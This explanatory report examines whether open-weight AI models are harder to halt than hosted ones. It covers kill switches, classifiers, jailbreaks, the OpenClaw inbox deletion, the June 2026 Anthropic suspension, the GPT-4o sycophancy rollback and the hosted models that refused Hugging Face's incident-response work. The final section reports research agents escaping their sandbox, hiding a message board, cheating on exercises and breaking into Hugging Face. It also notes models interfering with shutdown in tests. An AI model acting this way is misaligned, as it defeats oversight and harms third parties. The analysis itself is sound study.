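# Does running open-weight AI models locally make harmful AI easier or harder to stop?

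## What it means to halt an AI model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models are examples. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and people use the model over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT and Claude. Which arrangement makes a harmful AI easier to stop is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "stop" means.

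People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama. It describes seven levels of access, from models closed to outsiders to models published with their data and code and no restrictions on use. The most important boundary on that scale for stopping a model is the point at which the weights leave the developer's machines. A customer who adapts GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface can change how it behaves, but OpenAI keeps the weights. A Llama user has the weights, and a licence gives the developer only weak control over them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although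 the licence expressly forbade it.

Fine-tuning means adapting a finished model through further training. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning one usually costs a small fraction of that because it needs far less data and computing power. Whoever fine-tunes a model can publish the modified version.

Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware one owns or rents, and the person or organisation running a particular copy is its operator. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the processors for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost $200,000 or more in early 2025, although a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Someone who cannot afford the hardware can pay another company to run an open-weight model, which *Beyond Release* calls managed hosting. Such a customer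 can no more shut the model down than a ChatGPT subscriber can. Open weights give control to the people who hold and run a copy, and many users of open-weight models do not run their own.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that scans a company's network for weak points. The request could come from security staff preparing for an audit or from criminals planning a break-in, so somebody has to judge which it is.

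A request to a hosted model reaches the provider's servers with an account name or access key, and the provider can refuse it there. Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider can also limit how much a customer sends and block that customer at any time. If the request gets through, a filter may screen it before it reaches the model, which its developer has usually trained to decline some requests. A second filter may check the answer before it reaches the user. Each of these is a safeguard, a term that covers any measure meant to prevent harmful use, whether developers train it into the model or place it around the model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still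 get past such safeguards at a high rate, but the provider controls all of them and can tighten any of them the same day. Users can do little except stop sending requests. They cannot even insist on an earlier version of the model, since providers may change versions without notice.

The developer's role in a downloaded model ends before the operator makes a request. The developer chose the training data, trained in some refusals and published the weights. A platform such as Hugging Face, a central public library of models, then supplied the file. The platform can still take the page down, but this doesn't affect a copy already on the operator's disk. The operator needs no account to run the model, and no filter screens the request unless the operator has installed one. The answer appears on the operator's screen, and nobody else needs to know about it. The refusals trained into the weights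 remain, but an operator who dislikes them can often train them out.

Local control is an operator's power to stop, isolate, change or keep its own copy of a model. The operator can kill the program halfway through a sentence, unplug the network cable, erase the file, or keep one version running unchanged for ten years. Central control is one party's power to stop or change a model for all its users at once. Local control is somewhat less complete on rented hardware, because the cloud company can close the operator's account and take the machine back.

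### A program, a service and a capability

Stopping an AI can mean three very different things: ending a running program, shutting down a service that many people use, or denying everyone in the world access to a capability.

A running program is easy to halt because the computer is in a known place and somebody has authority over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, describes the off switch as a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, because people can disconnect the model, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware. It identifies harder cases, in which the dangerous activity involves several systems, crosses from one organisation into another, or has already produced results that other people have acted on.

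Whoever controls the servers that run a model as a service can stop it for all its users, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended its newest models after the US government restricted their export. No one can do this with an open-weight model, since any number of companies and individuals may be running it separately, and each can shut down only its own copy.

A capability is something that models can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and halting one model does not stop others from doing it. The June suspension illustrates this. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposes the government's action, argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded two times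 in ten. In the week of the ban, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and Z.ai followed within days with the open-weight GLM-5.2. The article concedes that none of this proves other models match Mythos, but an attacker who loses one model needs only another that is good enough for the task. Switching models in this way is called substitution, and it limits what anyone can achieve by halting a single model, hosted or not.

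Stopping a capability everywhere would take a much larger effort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop the development and deployment of the most advanced AI on demand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes some of the engineering. Governments would mainly control advanced chips, by limiting who can have them, monitoring what they run, or shutting them off. The paper also distinguishes restrictions on training a model from restrictions on inference, which means running a trained model. Restrictions on training would come too late for a dangerous model that already exists, such as an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so governments would have to restrict inference instead.

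Much of the disagreement over open weights comes from confusing these three meanings. People who say "you can always pull the plug" and people who say "nobody can pull the plug" can both be right about the same model, because the first group means a program on a machine one controls and the second means all the copies of a published model. The same confusion can make hosted models seem safer than they are. After a company shuts down a service and the news reports that the model is off, the danger may remain because the users who caused concern may have switched to another model within days.

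### The four steps of a halt

Halting a harmful AI activity means making it stop and stay stopped. Somebody has to notice the harm, decide to act, reach the copies responsible and prevent a restart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar set of conditions as the shutdown assumption, which is that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Preventing a restart is a separate step because a model is a file, and cutting the power ends the program but leaves the file intact.

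Take the network scan again, and suppose that the program has gone on to break into the company's systems.

A provider can notice harmful use more easily than almost anyone else because it sees requests from many customers and can spot patterns across them. With a self-hosted copy, the operator may be the only person who sees the requests. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as hard or impossible for others to monitor. A company under attack may well detect the intrusion, but it has no direct way to tell whether a model produced the traffic on its network, or which model did.

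The decision to halt a model is quick when the person who notices the harm is also the person who suffers it. An operator whose own AI agent starts deleting the wrong files has every reason to stop it and needs no one's permission. Local control doesn't help the victim when the operator is using the model to commit a break-in, because the only person who can stop the program wants it to run. A provider has no such stake in the break-in, but it may hesitate because a shutdown can harm other customers, some of whom may depend on the model for essential work.

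Hosted and open-weight models differ most in how hard it is to reach all the copies. The provider of a hosted model knows where its servers are, while the publisher of an open-weight model has, at best, a count of downloads, which doesn't include copies that people made from other copies.

Preventing a restart is hard with both hosted and local models. A provider that has banned a customer must keep them from returning under another name. An operator who stopped a local model on purpose can leave it off, but police who seize a criminal's computer cannot be sure that no second copy exists. If the aim was to stop the activity and not just the model, switching to another model defeats this step too.

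The halt fails if any of the four steps fails. Even if all four succeed, halting the model does not undo harm already done, such as data theft.

### Withdrawal, recall and patch

A developer might also withdraw, recall or patch a faulty model that is already in use. Withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it. Recalling it means getting existing copies returned, disabled or deleted. Patching it means repairing the fault in those copies and leaving them running.

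Withdrawal and recall have legal definitions in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, and the amended text of 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page keeps both. They are worth reading closely. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. Both definitions turn on the aim, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense and get hardly any copies back. "Deployer", moreover, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the hobbyist with a model on a home computer seems to fall outside the wording of recall altogether. (The Act also uses "operator" for a whole range of parties, including manufacturers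 and importers. In the sense used here, an operator is only whoever runs a copy.)

For a hosted model, withdrawal, recall and patching are much the same in practice, because each is a change on the provider's servers that takes effect with the next request. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model in minutes by taking the download page offline. But a recall would have to reach copies on other people's machines, which is why Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer can also publish a patched version but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Solaiman and colleagues list the operator's continued access to the same version of a model, without depending on anyone else, as a benefit of local hosting. Because outsiders cannot alter that copy, they cannot repair it either.

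### The two positions

Supporters of local control hold that users can rely only on a switch in their own hands. They argue that a provider, or a government with power over it, may use the provider's switch against the customer or fail to use it when the customer needs it. The newsletter Interconnects sums up this view as "not your weights, not your brain" in *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by early August, makes a similar argument, though it focuses more on lock-in and resilience than on off switches. It argues that customers should be able to run models wherever they need to, and that a few closed models create single points of failure. Nvidia added, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that defenders who cannot run advanced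 AI on their own infrastructure will respond too slowly in an attack. The signatories do accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Supporters of central control argue that nobody can stop a model that can't be withdrawn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because guardrails are very hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and no one can take them back after release. He acknowledges that open weights give customers more control, and he opposes banning them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter most sharply over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suspects it helps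 attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even if all went well.

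## What a user who runs the model can stop

The case for local control is strongest when an operator's own AI starts doing something the operator doesn't want, though a Claude or ChatGPT customer can usually stop a misbehaving agent too. Some of the control people credit to open weights comes from owning the computer the agent runs on.

### Stopping an agent

An agent is a program that uses a model to pursue a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model only generates text. When that text contains a command, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. The agent's credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) determine what those commands can reach. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), by the founder of the web-publishing system Drupal, gives the example of an agent that proposes to delete an article. Wherever the model's weights are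 stored, the permissions in the publishing system determine whether the article disappears, and the system may also let an editor restore it afterwards.

Someone who runs their own model can shut down the agent program, the model or both. A customer using a hosted model can't shut down the model, but if the agent program runs on their own computer, closing it is enough to stop the agent, because the model does nothing for the agent until it receives another request. Customers have less power over agents that run on the provider's servers. They can use whatever stop control the provider has built and withdraw the agent's access to their accounts.

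Cutting the network connection stops an agent that uses a hosted model more completely than one that uses a local model. An agent that can't reach its hosted model can't choose another step, although a command already running may finish. An agent whose model runs on the same machine loses email and the web but can keep deleting files from the disk.

Revoking credentials works equally well in both cases. It can also be done remotely, because the bank or email company enforces the change on its own servers. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Chandra Gnanasambandam, chief technology officer of the security company SailPoint, argues that companies should govern agents like privileged accounts from the outset, so that they can trace every action to a person and revoke any credential instantly. Someone who has casually given an agent lasting access to their main email account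 may have to work out how to withdraw that access while the agent is acting.

### The OpenClaw incident

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of an agent. She was using a Mac mini desktop computer to run OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people direct through chat apps. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

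Her real inbox was much bigger, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains why that mattered. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and the emails count towards that limit along with the chat. When the space runs out, the agent program compresses the older material and loses detail, a step called compaction. Compaction dropped Yue's instruction to wait, which was part of the ordinary chat, but kept the job of clearing out the inbox.

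At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on that machine, according to a message she later sent the agent, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

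The agent probably kept running because OpenClaw didn't recognize Yue's messages as stop commands, not because the model defied her. The program aborts a run when a message consists only of certain phrases. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of them, Tom's Hardware reports. Her longer messages apparently were not, so the program would have passed them to the model as ordinary text. A version numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and allowed for exclamation marks, according to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*. The Openclaw Newsletter announced the change among that week's releases. All three of her messages now appear, word for word, among the stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. By default, the program sends anything else a user types during a run to the model as guidance,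 so the model may or may not follow a request to stop in the user's own words. The user can instead kill the process, which doesn't depend on the model.

Yue's post does not say where the model ran, and her use of a Mac mini does not show that it ran locally. OpenClaw works with hosted models such as Claude as well as with local ones, according to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*. OpenClaw's own introduction recommended a paid Anthropic subscription and the hosted model Claude Opus 4.6, so her agent may well have been sending every request to a company's servers. She stopped it because she could reach the computer running the agent program, and that would have worked wherever the weights were. The incident is a good argument for keeping an off switch within reach, but it provides very little evidence about open weights.

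### What holding the weights adds

The clearest gain is a fixed version of the model. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, complains that providers frequently retire versions that people rely on. John Dickerson, the chief executive of Mozilla.ai, makes a related complaint in *Sovereign AI* (2026): hosted models change behind the scenes, so a customer's system can get worse although the customer has changed nothing. Someone who self-hosts can refuse an update, or try it and go back. If a new version starts approving bad invoices, the operator reloads last month's file and has the old model again within the hour. (Reloading the old model doesn't bring back money or files. That takes a backup or a refund, and hosted customers can arrange those too.)

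A fixed version also makes testing more useful, because the model in use is the same one that passed the test. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that developers, auditors and regulators can probe an open model for concealed faults before anyone depends on it, such as planting backdoors in the code it writes or sending unauthorised emails to the police about its users. Customers of a hosted model can test it too, but only by sending requests to whatever version the provider is serving that day. A user who runs the model can also examine the calculations inside it.

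Inspecting the weights is of limited help, though. The file holds billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. An operator may decide not to use a model after inspecting it, but inspection does little to show that something has gone wrong once an agent is running.

Running the model also gives users independence from a provider's decisions. In March 2026 Anthropic limited the use of its Claude subscriptions in open agent platforms. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) promptly showed affected users how to move their agents to open-weight models, either on their own hardware or through companies that host such models. It described the hosted route as the fastest. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer who disagrees with one can switch to another without buying hardware. People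 can therefore get some of the independence associated with self-hosting without self-hosting.

Dickerson recommends keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, even for people who use a closed one every day. "They can turn off access to things. And they do," he says of providers. His company makes software for switching between models, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sensible for anyone whose business would stop if one supplier cut off access.

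Most of these advantages have little to do with stopping an AI. An operator who holds the weights can keep a model running by preventing other people from switching it off or changing it. This is valuable to a hospital or a software company that has built its work around a model, and equally valuable to someone running a model that should be shut down.

### A local model in an emergency

Keeping one model running can sometimes help stop another. In July 2026, AI agents that later turned out to be OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders wanted their own AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

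The responders tried hosted models first. They had to submit many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" according to Hugging Face's later, fuller account. The responders switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own infrastructure. They used AI agents to read the log and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

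The responders got past the refusals by switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they might also have been able to do by renting it from a company that hosts it. Self-hosting kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside Hugging Face's own systems. It also prevented anyone else from cutting off the analysis halfway through.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. Otherwise, they may discover during a break-in that a provider's filters block their work. This advice is easier to follow for a company with plenty of processors. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether small firms should bother, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of analysis.

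Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A model that will read attack code for a defender may well also help an attacker write it.

GLM-5.2 helped the responders understand what had happened, but it did not stop the intruders. The responders shut them out by closing the faults that had let them in, rebuilding the compromised machines, and revoking and replacing the affected credentials. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it still did not know which model had driven the attack. A victim that controls its own computers can sometimes halt an attack without any control over the attacker's model.

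### Nobody watching

Yue was looking at her phone when the deletions began, so she lost only the email deleted within minutes rather than a whole night's worth. The appeal of an always-on agent is that its owner can do something else while it runs. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on the pleasure of waking to find that his agent has done eight hours of work. Other early users told Goldman that agents needed constant attention. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, compared one to a toddler. He was happy to have an agent scan his LinkedIn messages overnight but doubted he would let it answer customers while he slept.

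Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that is 95% accurate on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent, about 36% of 20-step runs would be free of mistakes at that accuracy, compared with 98% at 99.9% accuracy per step. Anadkat expected agents to improve, and they have improved since February. But people watch a reliable agent less closely, so when it does fail, the owner is more likely to be asleep or in a meeting.

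Limits that an operator sets in advance work without anyone watching. *Responsibility follows control* lists permissions, isolation, rate limits, human approval and rollback as the places where people can still prevent harm. But something other than the model has to enforce these limits. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had told her agent to wait for approval and had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in its files. Both steps only changed the text that the model interpreted. If the agent had been able to read the mailbox but not delete from it, the same compaction could not have made it delete her email. A customer using a hosted model can set that limit as easily as someone who self-hosts.

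### Work that has already moved

Killing every process on a computer stops an agent if all of it is running on that computer. According to United Nations University, the agent OpenClaw wakes every 30 minutes by default to check a to-do list, and scheduled jobs or messages from other people can also start it. Ending one run leaves these triggers active, so OpenClaw can start again even when it is behaving as intended. Its instructions give a separate command for stopping programs that the agent has started in the background, and the user has to ask the agent to run that command.

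An agent with the right credentials could also start a job in a cloud account or start another agent on someone else's machine. Those might keep running after the user shuts down the local computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived, isolated computing environments, so the responders had no single machine to unplug.

Open weights make it harder to stop an agent that copies its own program to a rented server and carries on there. If the agent uses a hosted model, the copy still has to send its requests to the provider, which can refuse them. To run without the provider, the agent would have to steal weights that the provider guards closely. An agent built on public weights can download the same file that its operator downloaded. It still needs a powerful enough computer, which it must pay for or break into. That is a serious obstacle for the largest models,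 but much less of one for a model that runs on a laptop. Once the copy is running, the original operator has no special power to stop it.

Some models have also interfered with shutdown commands in tests. If a stop command is only software on a machine where the agent can change files, the agent may be able to disable it. The agent cannot reach the machine's power plug or the list of valid passwords on the email company's servers. Nothing in Yue's account suggests that her agent interfered. It had lost an instruction, and her messages did not trigger the abort. But going to the machine and ending everything on it, as she did, is also the sounder remedy against an agent that does interfere, provided the agent has not already moved to another machine.

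### An operator who wants it running

Operators other than criminals may also want a harmful activity to continue. A company whose agent pesters thousands of strangers with sales messages may know what the agent is doing and be pleased with the results. The strangers can't turn the agent off, but if its model is hosted, they can at least complain to the provider.

Brooks has the best reply to this objection. He argues that parties other than the model's developer have always been able to prevent harm. Without any control over the model, banks can block suspicious payments, social media platforms can remove content, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys the ingredients of a weapon. *Responsibility follows control* makes a similar proposal for regulation, with duties for everyone who controls part of the process. Developers would test models before release, distributors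 would vouch for the files, companies building products would limit what agents can do, and users would answer for deliberate misuse.

Banks, platforms and suppliers can stop harms that have to pass through them. They are less effective if the harm is complete before any of them sees it, and a duty on the user deters only people who can be found. Because a release is effectively irreversible, Drupal founder Dries Buytaert would let a government block one if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that standard, though he thought one eventually would.

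### The argument from independence

Other advocates worry more about who might stop a good operator than about stopping bad ones. Blockchain Commons, which promotes what it calls self-sovereign computing, made this case in the week of Anthropic's June suspension. Its essay concedes that the immediate disruption was minor, since the suspended models were only days old and Anthropic's other models still worked. But its writer was alarmed by the demonstration that a government could switch off a leading model for everyone overnight. The essay predicts that access will next require identity checks and monitored sessions, and argues that anything that depends on someone else's approval is a permission and not a right. It quotes the AI researcher Ahmad Osman: "Claude is not your agent. Claude is Anthropic's agent, rented to you." The essay proposes that users own the model, the hardware and the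 cryptographic keys.

The June suspension supports part of this, since it also affected users who had done nothing wrong. That alone doesn't settle whether it was an abuse, and people who think the government had good reasons will see it as a safeguard that worked. If thousands of operators hold their own copies, an order affects only those who obey it, whether it is corrupt, mistaken or justified. The appeal of distributed control therefore depends on whether one is more afraid that someone will misuse a central off switch or that there won't be one when it's needed.

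Dickerson's favourite comparison, between independent AI systems and ARPANET, has the same problem. ARPANET was the American military network that preceded the internet, and its designers wanted messages to get through even if some of its computers failed. Dickerson admits that they gave little thought to security because they trusted the users, and that engineers then spent decades adding protections. A network that survives the loss of any part is useful to people who rely on it, but it is also very hard for anyone to turn off. Dickerson does want people to be able to cut off an AI system they no longer wish to be involved with, but that would end only their own involvement.

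Raffel has more doubts about his own side than most of these writers do. He worries that open-weight models are easier to misuse, although he thinks keeping all models closed would be an overreaction. He would like research to make malicious use prohibitively expensive, since he doesn't think anyone can make it impossible. He also points out that self-hosting takes more work than using a hosted model, because the user has to find a model that fits the hardware, decide how far to compress it, and choose software to run it. He estimates that the best open-weight models are around six months behind the best closed ones, but he expects them to be good enough for most work soon.

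People who run their own models are still not fully independent. They can keep today's model for as long as their hardware lasts, but most will eventually want a better one, which costs a great deal to train. Raffel notes that the strongest open-weight models come from a few rich companies, many of them Chinese. He fears that these companies will become less willing to share them as costs rise, so he wants much more public investment in open models.

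## How a developer stops a model it hosts

A developer that hosts its own model can block one answer, cut off one customer, or take the model away from everyone. Wider measures stop more misuse, but they also affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

### Blocking a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that filter requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier that detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task stops Fable from answering. The user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

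The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, which Anthropic described in July. They should always block work such as writing ransomware. They also block "high-risk dual use" work, which includes breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this every day with the owner's permission, but Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission. Lower-risk work, such as scanning systems that are open to the public, often gets through, though the classifiers stop a large fraction of it. They should allow benign work such as debugging.

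Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Even so, at least 95% of early Fable sessions ran without being rerouted to Opus, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

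Some harmful requests still get past the classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, unlocking either a specific behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or a whole range of them (a universal one). Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable by the end of June, but it doubts that any provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### Accounts and filters

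Someone whose request fails can rephrase it and try again, so providers also look at patterns over time. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admits has downsides with customers. If a provider finds repeated attempts at an attack in its records, it can close the account. Some companies want similar control over their own agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

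How precisely a provider can ban accounts depends on what it knows about its customers. It can ban an account that sent suspicious requests without knowing who owns it, but to ban everyone of a particular nationality, it must know every user's nationality. This mattered a great deal in June.

A provider can tighten a filter for all customers at once, either by widening the safety margin or by training a new classifier to recognise a particular jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier after the June suspension. More than 99% of the time, it blocks the technique that had caused the trouble, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes once it confirms their severity.

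### Going back to an earlier version

Sometimes the fault is in the model itself, and the provider's best option is to restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

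OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, they quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

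The repair took roughly a day and a half, counting from the first change to the system prompt. Noticing the problem took longer, even though it was visible in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI could have avoided the episode. Some of its expert testers said before launch that the model felt slightly off. But the formal test results were good, though none of the tests measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI chose to launch and later called this "the wrong call". One suspected cause of the flattery was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A provider that relies on its users' approval may be slow to notice harmful behaviour that those users like.

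### The June 2026 suspension

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models running. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that access was off for everyone by the following day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

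The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors could get around the models' guardrails. Officials may also have worried about a group linked to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this to anonymous sources and treats it as unconfirmed.

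Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that such a finding should not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases of leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with transparent rules and decisions based on technical facts.

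On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier and promised the government that it would give officials early access to its most capable models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and put staff and computing power into joint research. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report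 malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Was the order justified?

The suspension showed that a provider can cut off access to a model worldwide within hours, though even a fast and complete halt can still be a mistake.

Anthropic's strongest evidence against the order comes from its tests of other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, attackers without Fable could still do what the Amazon researchers had done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered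 both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes the order harder to defend.

The government still had some reason to be cautious. The model was three days old, and officials may not have known what else the technique could unlock. They could also reverse the order, and did, so the direct harm from a mistake was 19 days without Fable for most customers. If Anthropic had published the weights, officials could not have stopped the model first and investigated afterwards. But the change Anthropic made to Fable was to a filter, which it could have fixed while the model stayed online. The government would have had to trust the company during the weeks it took to develop and test that fix.

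The order was poorly targeted, however dangerous the models may be. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. The government wanted to keep the models from foreigners, but Americans lost them too, including security specialists who were using Mythos to defend American systems. Companies may now need to consider checking their users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Such checks would let companies obey a similar order more precisely, but every user would have to prove their identity. The order also could not restrict other developers' models, such as GLM-5.2, which was released days later.

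### When the provider doesn't notice

OpenAI held the weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and was running them on its own computers, so it could have stopped them at any time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe several occasions when it might have done so.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that its models had never solved. To measure the model's full capabilities, OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal server that did have access. Agents found ways to make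 this server send requests to the internet for them, and they also used it to post discoveries for each other. When they got stuck on the exercises, they looked for the answers on other companies' systems.

An internal team saw signs of the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test that was using the server in this way, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found a new route to the internet and rebuilt their message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

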